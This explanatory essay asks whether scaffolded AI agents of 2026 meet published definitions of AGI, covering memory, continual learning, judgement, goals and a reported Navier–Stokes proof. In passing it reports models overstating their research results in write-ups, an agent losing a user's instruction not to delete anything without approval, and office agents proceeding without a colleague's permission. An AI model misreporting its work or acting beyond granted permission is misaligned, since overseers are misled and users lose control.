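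It is hard to say whether the agents of late 2026 are Competent, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. In CoworkerBench, the average agent outscored professionals on everything except discretion. But Morris and colleagues also emphasise knowing when to ask for help, and agents in several office tests went ahead when they lacked a detail or a colleague's permission. This failing is serious because they would deny a system a level if it can't adequately do things that people typically can.

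Notes in a file count as memory under this framework because its first principle is to judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. An evaluator can therefore judge the model and its scaffold as one system.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from tools that a person fully controls to agents that act alone. The example for the highest level was an autonomous personal assistant, which the researchers listed in 2023 as "not yet unlocked" and expected to require an Exceptional AGI or better. Companies now sell assistants that fit much of this description, but they have not shown that their models are Exceptional. Most of these assistants still rely on approval prompts, whereas Morris and colleagues expected a fully autonomous agent to decide for itself when to consult someone. Greater autonomy is weak evidence of greater ability, because a user can increase an agent's autonomy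 by changing a permission, without changing the model.

### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on more than a century of research with human tests, and scores each of ten abilities out of ten.

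| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In the tests of this ability, a user might mention a phone number, teach the system a way of cleaning up data, or ask it to sign formal emails with "Best". The system has to remember this in a new session, after two days' or a week's worth of other experiences. An agent with a notes file could probably pass several of these tests, though recognising a voice from two days ago would be harder.

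However, testers must switch off external tools. The paper gives internet search as an example and doesn't mention notes, but it clearly doesn't treat stored text as a substitute for memory. It uses the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover up a weakness, and includes both long context windows and retrieval from a database. It favors something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

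One of their reasons is that long contexts take a lot of compute and don't scale to work that lasts weeks. Scaffolds have partly solved this with notes and compaction. The other reason is that finding stored facts is different from having an integrated memory. The workshop example supports this distinction, because the email about Ines Moreau's train was in the inbox the whole time, but nothing prompted the agent to look for it. A human organiser might have remembered the train on seeing her name.

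Counting notes as memory would raise GPT-5's total to at most 67. If testers also allowed internet search, the model could gain up to four more points for not making up facts. Most of the remaining gap is in abilities such as vision, speed and working memory, which notes do little to improve.

The decision about notes matters more if strong scores can't make up for a serious weakness. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) both object that, in an average, high scores elsewhere can hide a zero for memory. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0%, or about 61% if it had full marks for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues also see the problem and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

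GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are out of date. In May 2026, Google DeepMind moved closer to this approach with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists the mental abilities that an AGI should match. The paper found that existing tests covered too few of these abilities and lacked sound comparisons with people.

### The model or the whole system

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks it is a mistake to look for general intelligence in the model alone. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, he lists things that a pure language model lacks, including lasting memories, consistent goals and the executive function to keep to a plan. If someone insults a chatbot and then deletes the insult from its input, the chatbot retains no trace of it. Buckner compares the model to the human language faculty, which is only one part of a mind but can help organise the others. Children learning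 to tie their shoes, for example, may use a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order.

On this view, the whole system is the only sensible candidate for AGI. But most scaffolds are much simpler than what Buckner has in mind. He wants to combine the language model with other trained networks, such as ones for perception or imagination, whereas a scaffold mostly stores text and runs functions.

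*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also rates whole systems. Level 1 covers agents like AutoGPT and requires the use of at least three tools. Level 2 requires a week of continuous self-improvement, and level 3, labelled "Baby AGI", requires improvement in several fields. The original BabyAGI program had no tools, so it would not have reached level 1.

Testing a model by itself is also hard, because the test's own scaffold affects the score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a result from ARC, a family of tests with unfamiliar puzzles. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from the context. When testers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. The lower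 score therefore measures the model in a scaffold that retained less of its earlier work, rather than the model by itself.

Whether to test an agent with its notes, calendar and tools depends on what the test is for. An employer who wants to know whether the agent can organise a workshop should let it use them. A researcher who wants to know whether the network itself can learn should take the notes away. If the test compares an agent with people, the people should probably have a notebook too. Morris and colleagues left this last question open, but suggested following the conditions of real work.

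### Learning from experience

A good human assistant becomes more useful over six months, partly by learning things nobody could write down, such as when a colleague's polite reply means no. An agent's notes can grow over the same period, but its network stays the same until the developer releases a new model. Perhaps the most serious objection to calling such a system an early AGI is that it seems to start each day as a well-informed newcomer, whereas a person can learn a new job.

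One reply is that learning doesn't have to happen in the network. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, describes it with this formula:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the scaffold keeps, such as notes and written skills, and *e* for new experience. The update *U* can change *θ*, *s*, or both. When the weights are fixed, only *s* changes, but this still counts as learning if the agent does better on later tasks.

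The exam has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five connected assignments. In one task, the agent maintains a processor design. It first finds out which bug fixes the design lacks, then diagnoses one of the bugs, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes notes for customers who own older chips. Each assignment has about 27 requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to reach the next assignment. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next.

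Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold. It passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 28 of the 120 tasks when agents could revise a failed assignment once, after a hint about the kind of mistake.

| Assignment | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| Second | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| Third | 68 | 47 | 69% |
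| Fourth | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| Fifth | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The 47.7% is low partly because one failure ends a task, and the remaining assignments then count as failures. The agent passed 76% of the assignments it reached. Its pass rate neither rose nor fell steadily after the first assignment, but this is weak evidence about whether it learned, because later assignments have more requirements and the tasks in which it reaches them are probably easier for it.

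To isolate learning, the researchers would have to repeat the exam with the agent's notes erased before each task, a comparison they describe but did not run. Six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 16.8% in OpenClaw, so the scaffold matters, but the difference could come from something other than memory. The exam shows that agents often fail at long, connected work, but it doesn't show how much they learn from doing it.

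### Judgement in open-ended work

A scaffold can give a model more time and more attempts, but it can't easily make up for poor judgement. If the model can't recognise a good idea, more attempts may only produce more bad ones, and a second copy that rates the ideas is likely to misjudge the same ones.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups, which makes the failure worse because someone who read only the write-up might not realise that the method needed more work.

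CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, got a similar result in July. It gave agents research questions from researchers who had not yet published their own work on them, and asked those researchers to grade the agents' papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers, as MINT Research also reports. A different model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause the failures.

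One reply is that the human method was a hard target, because it had already succeeded and most researchers would probably have failed to match it too. Another is that two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task. But those models had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague request. This shows that a model can fill in many details of a research job by itself. But using established training methods requires less originality than inventing new ones.

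### Goals that come from outside

Agents such as dots and Muse work towards goals that people give them. One might argue that a general intelligence should also be able to decide what is worth doing. An agent's goal is only text in its record, and that text can disappear. When compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything without her approval, the agent had no commitment of its own to replace it.

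But neither definition of AGI requires a system to choose its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, which is about how to reach a goal, and Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability. Gao's agent also gets its goal from outside. Most employees work towards goals someone else chose, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

Agents also make many smaller choices about direction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions when Claude did incremental research. This percentage is hard to interpret because it counts every decision equally. If a person makes only one decision in twenty, but that decision is which problem to work on, the person still sets the goal.

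*Continual Learning Exam* treats choosing goals as an ability. It describes five tiers of learning, and an agent sets its own research goals only at the highest. It places current products such as Codex at the first tier, with signs of the second, at which an agent decides for itself what to learn from experience. Herd, however, saw goals written in ordinary language as an advantage, because people can read and change them. A developer might therefore choose never to build an agent at the highest tier, even if it were possible.

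### Famous theorems and ordinary jobs

In September 2026, agents solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for about 90 years. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's system constructed a flow in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and speeds become infinite within a finite time.

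TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result caused controversy. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

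Agents did much worse at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether they can complete freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, from beginning to end. The best model succeeded at 16.1% of them in July, up from 2.5% for the best in October 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). In November, Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task.

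Part of the explanation is that a mathematical problem can be solved by one success among many failures. If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *q*, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*

If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Agents that share their partial results are not independent, but they can also succeed after many failures, as long as a program such as Lean can identify the correct proof. Someone who orders an animation has no such program and won't watch 10,000 versions. In office work, the first attempt may be final, for example if it is an email to a customer.

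The mathematical problem also came with a complete statement of what the agents had to prove, whereas an office agent often has to discover what its job requires, including unwritten rules.

There are far too many possible proofs for the agents to have tried them all, so they must have been able to recognise promising approaches. This weakens the objection about judgement, at least where an agent can test its ideas quickly and reliably. The result is weaker evidence about the scaffold. To find out how much the team of agents added, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same computing power without the team. In Brilliantov and colleagues' smaller test, adding agents did not help.

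The proof also has little effect on whether such a system counts as an AGI. *Levels of AGI* rates systems by their performance across most tasks, so a superhuman result in one field is not enough to raise a system's level. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not raise its score. Better long-term memory, such as remembering a phone number for two days without notes, could help it gain a point.
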